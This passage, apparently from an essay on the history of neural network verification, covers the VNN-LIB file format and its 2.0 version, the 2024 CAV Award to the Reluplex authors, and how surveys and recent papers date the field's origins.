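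The common file format, VNN-LIB, became the competition's standard in the same year. Its first version was a subset of SMT-LIB, the language of SMT solvers, so the SMT tradition shaped how all the tools, including those from machine learning, receive their problems. This version allowed only one network per query. Global robustness, which Katz and colleagues defined in 2017, compares two copies of a network, so users had to merge the copies into one file first. As Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) explain in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, a solver cannot share bounds between merged copies. The second version lets a query declare several networks and state that two of them are equal. Matthew Daggitt announced it on the mailing list vnn-list on 14 December 2025, and by July 2026 every benchmark in the competition's regular track was available in the new format.

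### The CAV Award

In 2024, CAV gave its annual award for fundamental contributions to Clark Barrett, David Dill, Kyle Julian, Guy Katz and Mykel Kochenderfer, who wrote Reluplex. According to the citation, the algorithm "successfully applied computer-aided verification techniques to real-world deep neural networks". "Real-world" is somewhat overstated, since the ACAS Xu networks it was tested on were prototypes.

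The citation does not call Reluplex the first neural network verifier or credit it with founding a field. The award's rules require a contribution to be between five and 25 years old, so Pulina and Tacchella's 2010 paper was eligible too. By 2026, no one had received the award for that paper, Planet, DLV or the mixed-integer encodings. This is weak evidence against them, because the committee considers only nominated work. Barrett and Dill of the Reluplex team and Harald Ruess of the Munich group had already shared the 2021 award for helping to develop SMT solving, whose techniques the new field borrowed.

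### How researchers tell the story

Published histories differ partly because they define the subject differently. Leofante's survey is about automated reasoning, so it starts in 2010 and leaves certified training out of its table. The table also omits Lomuscio and Maganti, and the text credits Reluplex with 1,800 ReLU nodes, six times the actual number. Huang's survey also covers incomplete methods, but its summary table omits Scheibler's group and Tjeng and Tedrake. The survey by Meng and colleagues covers only work whose main contribution concerns robustness.

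More recent papers tend to give a shorter history. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (October 2026) traces complete verifiers from Reluplex through Marabou to NeuralSAT and omits Planet, DLV and the mixed-integer encodings. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025), however, still cites Reluplex, Planet and DLV.

The first automated verifier dates from 2010, but a field also needs people who work on one another's problems, and 2017 is the better date for when that began. Eleven of the 17 works in Leofante's table come from that year, and by 2020 there were regular workshops, surveys and a competition. Reluplex deserves only part of the credit. Histories that begin with it and skip its rivals leave out the triangle relaxation and the mixed-integer encoding, both of which α,β-CROWN still used in some form in 2026.
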